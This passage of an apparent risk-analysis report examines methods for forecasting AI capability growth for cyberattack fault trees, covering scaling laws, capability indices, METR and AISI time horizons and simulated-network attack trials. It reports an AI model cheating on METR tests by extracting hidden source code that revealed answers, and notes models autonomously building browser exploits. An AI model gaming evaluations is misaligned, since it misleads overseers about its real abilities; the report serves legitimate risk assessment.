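The tests on agents, models that take many actions in a row to complete a task, used a different cut-off. Because the compute behind commercial models is secret, Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of performers on each benchmark: GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The fit predicted their scores accurately from models that scored more than 10 points lower. But these are very few test cases, and when the researchers held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the predictions were somewhat too low.

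Predicting how future models will perform is a more convincing test than predicting held-out data, since a researcher can keep adjusting a method until it fits the held-out models. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The forecasts for the emergent tasks held up well. The researchers described the GSM8K forecast for models that answer directly as "a bit off", though it was still closer than one based on compute.

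This is good evidence for the link from capability to task performance, but it doesn't test the link from training inputs to capability. Ruan and colleagues measured the new models' benchmark scores before predicting their performance on the other tasks, and a risk forecaster doesn't have those scores for a model that doesn't exist yet. Step 3 can supply them if the next model belongs to a known family and its developer keeps the same recipe, but developers rarely keep the same recipe for a new generation.

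The formulas also show how much a model's measured performance depends on the effort put into testing it. Ruan and colleagues fitted one GSM8K curve to models that answer directly and another to models prompted to write out their reasoning first.

| Llama 2-equivalent compute | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 × 10²² | 6% | 17% | 10 points |
| 8.4 × 10²³ | 17% | 61% | 44 points |

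Better prompting raised the smaller model's success rate by 10 points. Adding the same 10 points to the larger model's rate would give a prediction of 27% instead of 61%. Test effort can therefore change the slope of a task-success curve, so adding a constant won't correct a forecast based on weak testing.

### Forecasting from the release date

Pimpale and colleagues wanted forecasts for models that nobody had tested yet, so they replaced compute with the release date. They fit two curves:

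rating = c × date + d
p = 1/(1 + exp(−(e × rating + f)))

They fit the straight line only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had outperformed. They fit the sigmoid to all models, assuming that a given rating implies the same benchmark score whether or not the model was at the frontier.

The rating can be the first principal component or an Elo score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. As in chess, beating a strong opponent raises a model's Elo score more than beating a weak one. Elo scores are available for almost every leading model, but they reflect what people like as well as what models can do, and they depend on which other models are in the pool. Elo and the first component agree only moderately, with one explaining 74% of the variation in the other.

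Pimpale and colleagues backtested six versions of the method on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by date into four groups and predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error for frontier models in percentage points (the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight).

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
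|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo score | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute in both two-step methods. Much of the remaining error seems to come from the sigmoid. When Pimpale and colleagues gave the sigmoid each model's true Elo score, so that there was no trend to extrapolate, its predictions were still off by 8.0 points on average across all models.

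The test also provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead, because some of the periods it covered lasted only two months. All six benchmarks consist of questions or instructions with a single reply, while the method's main use in the paper was to forecast agents' performance.

### The forecasts for early 2026

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo version to forecast two kinds of score for January 2026. The low-effort forecast came from 17 models with the same simple setup, which had a command line, a way to run Python, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages per task. The high-effort forecast added the best published results. At the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with the simple setup and 62% with the best public one.

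For SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts were 54% with low effort and 87% with high effort. The best published scores were about 81%, the figure Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the high-effort forecast was about 6 points too high. The low-effort forecast was about 20 points too low, since the same model solved about 74% with little beyond a command line.

The comparison is not exact, because Claude Opus 4.5 reasons at length before it acts and the 2025 forecast did not account for that. The same omission is probably why the forecast failed. Developers had trained newer models to plan, check their work and try again, which older models could do only with elaborate software tools. Pimpale and colleagues expected good tools to add 33 points, but they added about 7.

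On Cybench's hacking exercises, the low-effort forecast was 55% and the high-effort forecast was 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 55% by October 2025, and by 2026 the best models could solve nearly all of the benchmark. Even the high-effort forecast did not reach 90% until December 2026. Pimpale and colleagues had noticed that their two Cybench forecasts were suspiciously close. They suggested that far fewer people had tried to get good results on Cybench than on SWE-bench, which would mean that the high-effort forecast was also based on low-effort results.

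The worse of these errors was on the benchmark closest to a real attack, and it was an underestimate, which is dangerous because it understates the risk. An analyst who gave each of five required steps a 66% chance of success, when the right figure was 95%, would have estimated a 13% chance of success for the whole attack instead of 77%.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, and were more open about their uncertainty. Their best guess was that models would match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. For a safety team deciding when to have protections ready, an interval of nearly eight years is mainly a reason to start now.

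### The best score that compute can buy

Most scaling laws describe a typical model. But an attacker can choose among all the models available, so it may be more useful to know how well the best ones do. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, which is the score that only 2% of models exceed. Their curve is a sigmoid with an adjustable floor and ceiling:

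q = y₀ + L/(1 + exp(−(a + b log C)))

Here y₀ is the floor, y₀ + L is the ceiling and C is the compute for the first stage of training.

Zhang and colleagues fit their curve to the 98th percentile of the data, whereas an ordinary fit would run through the middle. To do this, they penalize models above the curve more heavily than models below it. A model 10 points above adds 9.8 to the penalty, while a model 10 points below adds only 0.2. The total penalty is smallest when about 2% of models are above the curve.

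Zhang and colleagues fit a percentile rather than the single best score because the best score may be an outlier. One small model built on Llama 3.2 scored 83% on a reasoning benchmark, while the next best built on the same base scored 36%. They don't explain the gap, but a gap like this can mean that the model was trained on the test questions. If the outlier really is that capable, though, a percentile can understate the risk, because an attacker needs only one such model.

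The data cover about 5,000 models from a public leaderboard and another 2,400 that the researchers tested themselves. They divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others lasting three months each, then fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, new models beat the old curve more than the intended 2% of the time, and the same happened to a lesser degree on a benchmark of following instructions.

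The sigmoid's average error of 2.2 points is less impressive than it sounds, because the curve is meant to have 98% of models below it. If only 96% are below it, the error is just 2 points, but twice as many models as intended are above it. A flat line that ignores compute had an average error of 3.6 points.

The more important limit is that the tests did not involve extrapolation. Zhang and colleagues deliberately compared only levels of compute that appeared in both periods. Their results show that a model trained this quarter will usually do about as well as one trained last quarter with the same compute. The next generation of leading models will use more compute than any model in the data, and the study did not test whether the curve holds at that scale.

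The check on models released up to March 2026 covers a longer period, but most of the newer models had 34 billion parameters or fewer, so it does not extend the test to larger scales. The old curves still marked the upper limit on most tasks, again except in mathematics, where the limit rose mainly for the models with the most compute.

A relation that looks stable can still shift a lot, as it did for mathematics. In a related fit that uses model size and date, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best mathematics score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% between the start and end of their data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general knowledge test, it rose from 15% to 52%. Much of the change in mathematics came from what developers do after the first stage of training. Models that had completed only that stage were already close to the curve on knowledge but far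 below it on mathematics.

An analyst who finds that a dangerous skill depends on compute in a stable way should ask whether the skill mainly requires knowledge or can be taught through practice on problems that a computer can check, like mathematics and much of programming. The first kind may require a larger model, but a small model may acquire the second within a year or two. Finding and exploiting software flaws looks more like the second kind.

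### Has the trend changed slope?

The most widely used capability score today is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research organization Epoch AI. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues to put models on one scale, based on each model's results on at least four of more than three dozen benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 24 points apart on the index and 1.05 apart on the original scale of Ho and colleagues, so one unit on the original scale equals roughly 23 index points.

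Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The method uses no information about dates or compute, so the researchers can't have built this change into the scores. They tried eight curves, including a single straight line, a line with a bend, and separate lines for models with and without reasoning training. They also varied how they counted release dates, because a company that releases models more often can appear to progress faster, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

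A later analysis by Epoch AI separates reasoning models from those without reasoning. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. This fits the idea that a new training method caused the acceleration, but the timing doesn't prove it, and the combined trend sped up some months before the first reasoning models were released.

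A forecaster in June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet had just set the record at 130, could not have known about the bend. Extending the old trend of 8 points a year would have given about 139 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. That 11-point error is about half a unit on Ho and colleagues' scale. In the five-step attack used earlier, an error of that size is enough to produce a forecast of 3% when the true probability is 14%.

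The trend may be bending again. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June, and at 14 points a year the record should have reached about 168 by November, so the new score came roughly five months ahead of the trend. Bogaart and colleagues point out that this is only one data point.

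Globaia reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, concluded in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR used Anthropic's own version of the index and included models the company had not released. If METR is right, the public index should show the same acceleration once those models are released. Outsiders can't check the figures, and METR said that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

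Measurement error makes a new bend in the trend hard to spot. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, a range equal to about half a year of progress. Scores also change as Epoch AI adds results and revises its method. An earlier edition of the index gave GPT-6 Astra 166 instead of 169. Comparing models within one edition is safer, since a few points' difference between editions can look like a jump.

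In 2026, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the scores, as Barry explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new method gives better-justified ranges and the probability that one model is more capable than another. For example, it gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average, so it doesn't explain Claude Fable 5.2's lead. The better ranges do help with fault trees, because a simulation can draw the capability score from them.

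For a future model, the analyst also has to allow for uncertainty about the trend itself. Gains of 8 and 15 points a year lead to scores 7 points apart after one year, about the full width of the interval for Claude Fable 5, and 14 points apart after two. Beyond the next release or so, the choice of slope affects the forecast more than the precision of today's measurements does.

### What one score leaves out

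Recent models still differ in their strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and scored 170 in mathematics, but it trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering. An analyst who used the overall score to estimate the chance that each model can write malware would rank the two in the wrong order.

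A subject-specific score solves part of this problem for existing models. Epoch AI has one for cybersecurity, on which the best model with published parameters was six to seven months behind the best closed models in October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Such scores are harder to predict for a future model. When Zhang and colleagues applied principal component analysis to their own data, only the first component clearly rose with compute. The second and third, which capture where a model is unusually strong or weak, stayed nearly flat. A forecaster can extend the general trend but has little basis for predicting the next model's specialities, which depend on what its developer chooses to train.

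Specialities can matter a lot for a single task. In Ruan and colleagues' formula for three-digit subtraction, the weight on the third component is more than six times the weight on the first. Models vary much less on the third component, but a small difference there can still determine whether a model succeeds. Keeping three components instead of one gave the most reliable predictions across their tasks.

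New training methods can also change how a score relates to performance on a task. The sigmoid that predicts task performance from a rating relies on models with the same rating doing equally well, however developers trained them. The SWE-bench forecast went wrong partly because that stopped being true for models with simple tools. The opposite error could occur if developers train heavily on mathematics and programming, which make up much of any list of benchmarks, because the overall score may then rise faster than skills such as deceiving a person over the phone.

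Finally, good benchmark results don't guarantee success at real work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that the models could not yet replace its staff. The benchmarks may also be faulty. In October 2026, Epoch AI had enough information to judge four of them and rated three as flawed.

Capability scores can also understate the danger. Epoch AI also tested GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with published parameters, on a real kind of attack. Developers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to work out what it repairs. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3 did this without human help for six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The resulting web pages could read files on a visitor's computer. The model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, had scored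 10 points below the best model in June 2026, so someone tracking only the record score would have overlooked this family.

The researchers could not repeat the attack on Google's Chrome browser, although they think a stronger model or better prompting might succeed. Since the same model succeeded against one browser and failed against the other, a fault tree would need a separate basic event for each browser, with its own capability threshold. An analyst could easily use a single event instead, "the model exploits a flaw in the victim's browser", with one probability for each capability score, and miss this difference. The general score does not show how far apart the two thresholds are.

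## Time horizons: forecasting from task length

A time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Time horizons suit fault trees because analysts can often estimate how long a step would take an expert, even when they can't say which benchmark score it requires. METR's estimates also go back to models from 2019, so forecasters have a trend to extend. The trend is fairly solid, but the tasks are now too easy to measure the newest models well, and small changes in the doubling time or the shape of the curve can greatly change the estimated probability that a model completes a chain of steps.

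### From human working time to a doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a paper from METR, introduced the method. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. The researchers timed professionals with about five years' experience on most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

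Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a sigmoid to its successes and failures:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. This is the same task-success curve as before, with ln h as the capability score and ln t as the capability threshold. The horizon at any other success rate follows from it:

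horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% success, the bracket equals 1/4. With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and each doubling of the horizon adds about 0.7 to the logit of success. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to 0.7 to 0.54 logits per doubling.

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons, plotted against their release dates. From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

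Kwa and colleagues trust this trend more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would lengthen every model's horizon by the same factor and leave the slope unchanged. A re-analysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports this view. Treating the human task times differently changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

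The choice of starting date matters more. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. The doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Over one year, those rates multiply the horizon by 3.6, 6.9 and 17.

### Running out of long tasks

The table gives METR's 50% horizons for some leading models. The first four figures come from the January 2026 revision.

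| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

The intervals widen towards the bottom because METR has few tasks that the newest models fail. No task in the set is longer than 30 hours, and METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote about Opus 4.6, according to Understanding AI.

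With so little data on long tasks, results on trivial tasks can distort the estimate. In March 2026, METR (2026) altered the Opus 4.6 data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted sigmoid shallow, and a shallow curve stays above 50% for longer. The same month, METR corrected a mistake that had made all its curves slightly too shallow, which shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Excluding publicly available tasks would cut Opus 4.6's horizon to just over 7 hours. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve.

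The time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how the testers treat cheating. METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

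The usual rule makes sense for testing whether a model can do the assigned work. It is less clearly right for estimating cyber risk, because breaking into the test environment is itself a small act of hacking, and a criminal would not mind if the model reached the goal by an unintended route.

METR has since added harder tasks in an update published on November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse when a task calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

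### The cyber horizon

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, applies the same method to hacking. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. Experts made timed attempts at over a third of the tasks, and AISI estimated the length of the rest. It reports the horizon at 80% success and allows each model 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes under these conditions.

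In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Leaving out any single model kept the second estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both models were well above the two trends.

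It is hard to say how far above. Only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the token limit. The data therefore give a lower bound for the two models' horizons but barely constrain how long they could be.

The token limit makes models comparable and keeps success rates low enough to calculate a time horizon. But an attacker can use more tokens than the limit allows. AISI also found that recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the time horizon for a well-funded attacker may be growing faster than the published trend.

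### What the revision does to a fault tree

An example shows how much the change from 8 months to 4.7 matters. Suppose an attack needs five steps, each of which would take an expert four times as long as the model's current 50% horizon, and suppose each doubling of the horizon adds 0.7 to the logit of success on each step. Each step is two doublings beyond the current horizon, so its logit is −1.4 and its chance of success is about 20%.

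If the time horizon doubles every 8 months, it doubles 1.5 times in a year, which raises the logit to −0.35. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it doubles 2.55 times in a year, which raises the logit to about +0.39. As before, the steps are independent once the model's capability is fixed.

| | One step | All five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.03% |
| In a year, doubling every 8 months | 41% | 1.2% |
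| In a year, doubling every 4.7 months | 60% | 7.5% |

An analyst who did this calculation in November 2025 and repeated it in February 2026 would have got a forecast about six times as high, only because the estimate of the trend had changed. For a single step, the same revision raises the forecast by less than half.

The revision's effect also depends on the slope. At 0.5 logits per doubling instead of 0.7, the revision multiplies the five-step forecast by 3.7. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 suggest an even shallower curve, since the model's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon.

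This also makes it risky to convert AISI's 80% horizons into the 50% horizons that the example needs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes corresponds to a 50% horizon of about an hour if the gap is fourfold, and more than two and a half hours if it is tenfold.

Success rates rise gradually on both trends. With 0.7 logits per doubling, a step takes about four years to go from 10% to 90% success on the slower trend and two and a half years on the faster one. A particular step can still change more abruptly than these averages.

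### A constant rate of failure

METR chose the sigmoid because it is a standard curve in psychological testing and fits the data reasonably well. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model for the same data, in which an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. Its success rate then halves with every additional 50% horizon of length, much as a radioactive substance decays:

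p = 2^(−t/h)

In fault-tree terms, this treats a long task as an AND gate over many small steps, so a mistake in any one step makes the whole task fail.

In its March 2026 analysis, METR tested a more general curve, the Weibull survival curve, p = 2^(−(t/h)^k), but not this exact one. The Weibull curve is the same as Ord's model when k = 1, and its failure rate falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. The table compares the three curves, using 0.7 logits per doubling for the sigmoid and k = 0.7 for the Weibull curve.

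| Task length | Sigmoid | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the 50% horizon | 99.1% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| 1/4 of the horizon | 80% | 84% | 77% |
| 4 times the horizon | 20% | 6.3% | 16% |
| 10 times the horizon | 8.9% | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 20 times the horizon | 4.6% | 0.0001% | 0.35% |

The curves are hard to tell apart near the horizon, where METR has most of its useful data, but they give very different values far beyond it. Modeling the risk of a serious attack often requires those distant values, because the task is long and even a small chance of success matters if many people try. For 100,000 independent attempts at a task ten times the horizon, the sigmoid predicts about 8,900 successes and the constant-rate model about 100.

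The three curves also give different horizons at very high reliability. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon is about 10 minutes with a constant failure rate, 8 minutes with the sigmoid and less than 2 minutes with the Weibull curve. The difference matters when an attack has many steps, or when one mistake would alert the defenders.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates to each other. This supports a forecast of the 99% horizon's growth rate but doesn't give its starting value. Success rates may also have a ceiling, because models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. One of METR's alternative curves caps success at 99.5%,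 and under that cap no task would be short enough for a 99.9% success rate.

The evidence is against a strictly constant rate. A constant rate would make the 80% horizon 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues measured a gap of four to six times, which corresponds to a k of about 0.8 to 0.6. METR also tested how well each curve predicted results on held-out tasks. The Weibull curve did about as well as the original sigmoid, and a sigmoid with the same slope for every model did best.

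Newer models also recover from mistakes, which the constant-rate model doesn't allow for. Among the failed attempts Kwa and colleagues examined, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31, while OpenAI's later o1 did so in 2 of 32.

Ord's model could still be right about each individual task even though it is wrong about the average. Suppose half of all tasks have a 50% horizon of 1 hour and the other half have one of 16 hours, each with a constant failure rate. The average success rate is then 45% on four-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks, because an AI still completes half of the easier 16-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 45% at four hours would give only 4% at 16 hours. An analyst who knows that a step is of the harder kind should therefore expect success to fall much faster with task length than it does on METR's curve.

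For fault trees, the constant-rate model has the clear advantage that its answer doesn't depend on how the analyst divides up the attack. Five steps, each four times the horizon, have the same joint probability as one step of twenty times the horizon. With the sigmoid, the joint probability is 0.03% for the five steps and 4.6% for the single step, about 150 times as much. METR avoids this problem by choosing test tasks that are hard to split into independent pieces. Attacks are often easy to split, so an analyst who uses the sigmoid should choose steps that resemble METR's tasks and check how much a different division changes the result.

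The constant-rate model is also more sensitive to the trend. In the five-step example, the chance of success in a year under this model is 0.7% with the 8-month doubling time and 9.4% with the 4.7-month one. Revising the doubling time multiplies the forecast by 13 instead of six.

### Does human time measure difficulty?

Tasks that take a person the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, although the reasoning above assumes they are about equally hard. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% chance of success on a step of a given length therefore partly reflects the chance that the step is of a kind the model can do. This limits the benefit of retrying. Ten independent attempts at 50% would almost certainly produce a success, but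 if the model can't do a third of such steps, no number of attempts will raise the chance above about two thirds.

Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length. It hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

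This also affects the trend. On METR's enlarged set, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the following year, had one of about 57 minutes. The leading models therefore crossed the flat stretch while horizons seemed to accelerate, so some of that acceleration may come from the tasks. AISI's 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is in the same range. If hacking tasks have a similar flat stretch, the revision from 8 months to 4.7 months may also be partly due to it.

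A task's length also depends on whose time is counted. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times implied. An analyst who asks an experienced intruder how long a step takes may therefore get an answer that is too short, as a maintainer's would be. If a contractor would take five times as long, a step that seems to be four times the model's horizon is really twenty times the horizon, and the sigmoid gives the model a 4.6% chance of success instead of 20%.

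Some dangerous tasks take a long time for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Growing a cell culture may take weeks, most of which a person spends waiting. Other tasks have no recorded human time because nobody has completed them. METR's existing timings are also rough. It estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four.

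Real attacks are also messier than test tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Performance on the messier half improved at a similar pace, though, so there is clearer evidence that messiness lowers performance than that it slows improvement. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports a similar pattern beyond software development, in fields such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, where horizons also grew exponentially but from very different levels.

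Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is much larger in practice. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work, Naam compares 80% horizons on real tasks with METR-style horizons for the same models. The METR-style horizons were 33 times longer than the real-task horizons at OpenAI and 41 times longer at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

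METR's tasks could no longer measure such models well, so Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That extrapolation may be too high, but even a much smaller gap would matter. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or two years of progress at AISI's faster rate.

The appropriate time horizon depends on the step in the fault tree. Finding a flaw in a program resembles METR's tasks, because the model can run its exploit and immediately see whether it works. Moving through a defended network unnoticed is closer to messy office work, where feedback is late and ambiguous. Using one horizon for both steps would probably make the first look too hard or the second look too easy.

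### A new trend or a single jump

AISI says it is unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 belong to a new, faster trend or are an isolated break from the old one. If the break is isolated, the time horizon would grow at the old rate from a higher level. If the trend is new, the horizon would continue to grow at the faster rate, and the error in a forecast based on the old rate would increase every month.

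Suppose, again for illustration, that the new rate is a doubling every three months, and that an analyst has already updated the current horizon to include the jump. If each step of the five-step attack is four times as long as that horizon, the old 4.7-month rate gives the attack a 7.5% chance of success a year from now, as before, while the three-month rate gives it a 33% chance.

METR's software results show less of a break. AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, and that including Mythos Preview shortens this only to 4.0 months. An earlier prediction of a jump also failed. According to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), developers' great expansion of reinforcement learning had been a reason to expect an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. Instead, the doubling time shortened from about 185 days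 in 2024 to 135 in 2025, without any very large jumps. However, METR's tasks could not have clearly shown a large jump in 2026, because Mythos Preview was already near the limit of what they can measure.

The measurements are too imprecise to show quickly which doubling time is right. OpenAI's o3 came out in April 2025 with a horizon of two hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed a little under ten months later. Extrapolating from o3 with METR's three doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days gives horizons of roughly 6, 10 and 20 hours for Opus 4.6. All three fall within the model's measured interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

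Even people who work closely with the data have had trouble forecasting time horizons. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 hours and the same chance that it would be above about 40. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already thought the forecast much too low. But METR's measurements on the tasks Cotra based the forecast on stop being reliable at 16 hours, well below the forecast's median, so those tasks can't be used to measure how wrong it was.

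## Repeated trials of complete simulated attacks

A time horizon describes success on separate tasks, so an analyst still has to assume how the steps of an attack combine. AISI tests the combination with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. If a model completes the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, 30% is a direct estimate of the probability that all the steps succeed, which is the output of an AND gate. The results changed very abruptly twice in 2026, but the number of attempts is small and no security team defends the networks.

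### The Last Ones

AISI has tested more model generations on The Last Ones than on any other range. The Decoder describes it as about 20 machines across four connected networks. A model starts with no passwords and must reach a protected database. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A model gets credit for each step it completes, even if it doesn't finish the attack.

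Anterola and colleagues collected the results for successive models. The table corrects their figures for Mythos Preview using AISI's reports, because AISI tested two versions of that model.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
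| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | – | – | 6 of 10 |

The entries for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 also need qualification. According to AISI, only five of the Opus 4.5 attempts ran to the full budget of 100 million tokens, and the other ten stopped at 10 million. AISI later gave the GPT-5.5 result as 3 of 10.

Anterola and colleagues list Mythos Preview with an average of 22 steps and 6 complete attacks, but the average comes from the first version and the 6 from the newer one. Together, these figures make it look as if Mythos Preview got only as far as GPT-5.5 on average, despite finishing three times as often. The newer version's average was probably higher than 22. Its six complete attacks account for 192 steps, and ten attempts averaging 22 would total 220, so its four failures would have averaged only 7 steps, fewer than Opus 4.5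 managed.

Two models with the same average can still differ in whether they ever complete the attack, which is the difference that matters for harm. A model that always stops at step 22, without reaching the database, has the same average as one that reaches it and finishes the attack in three out of ten trials but otherwise stops around step 18.

### From average progress to complete attacks

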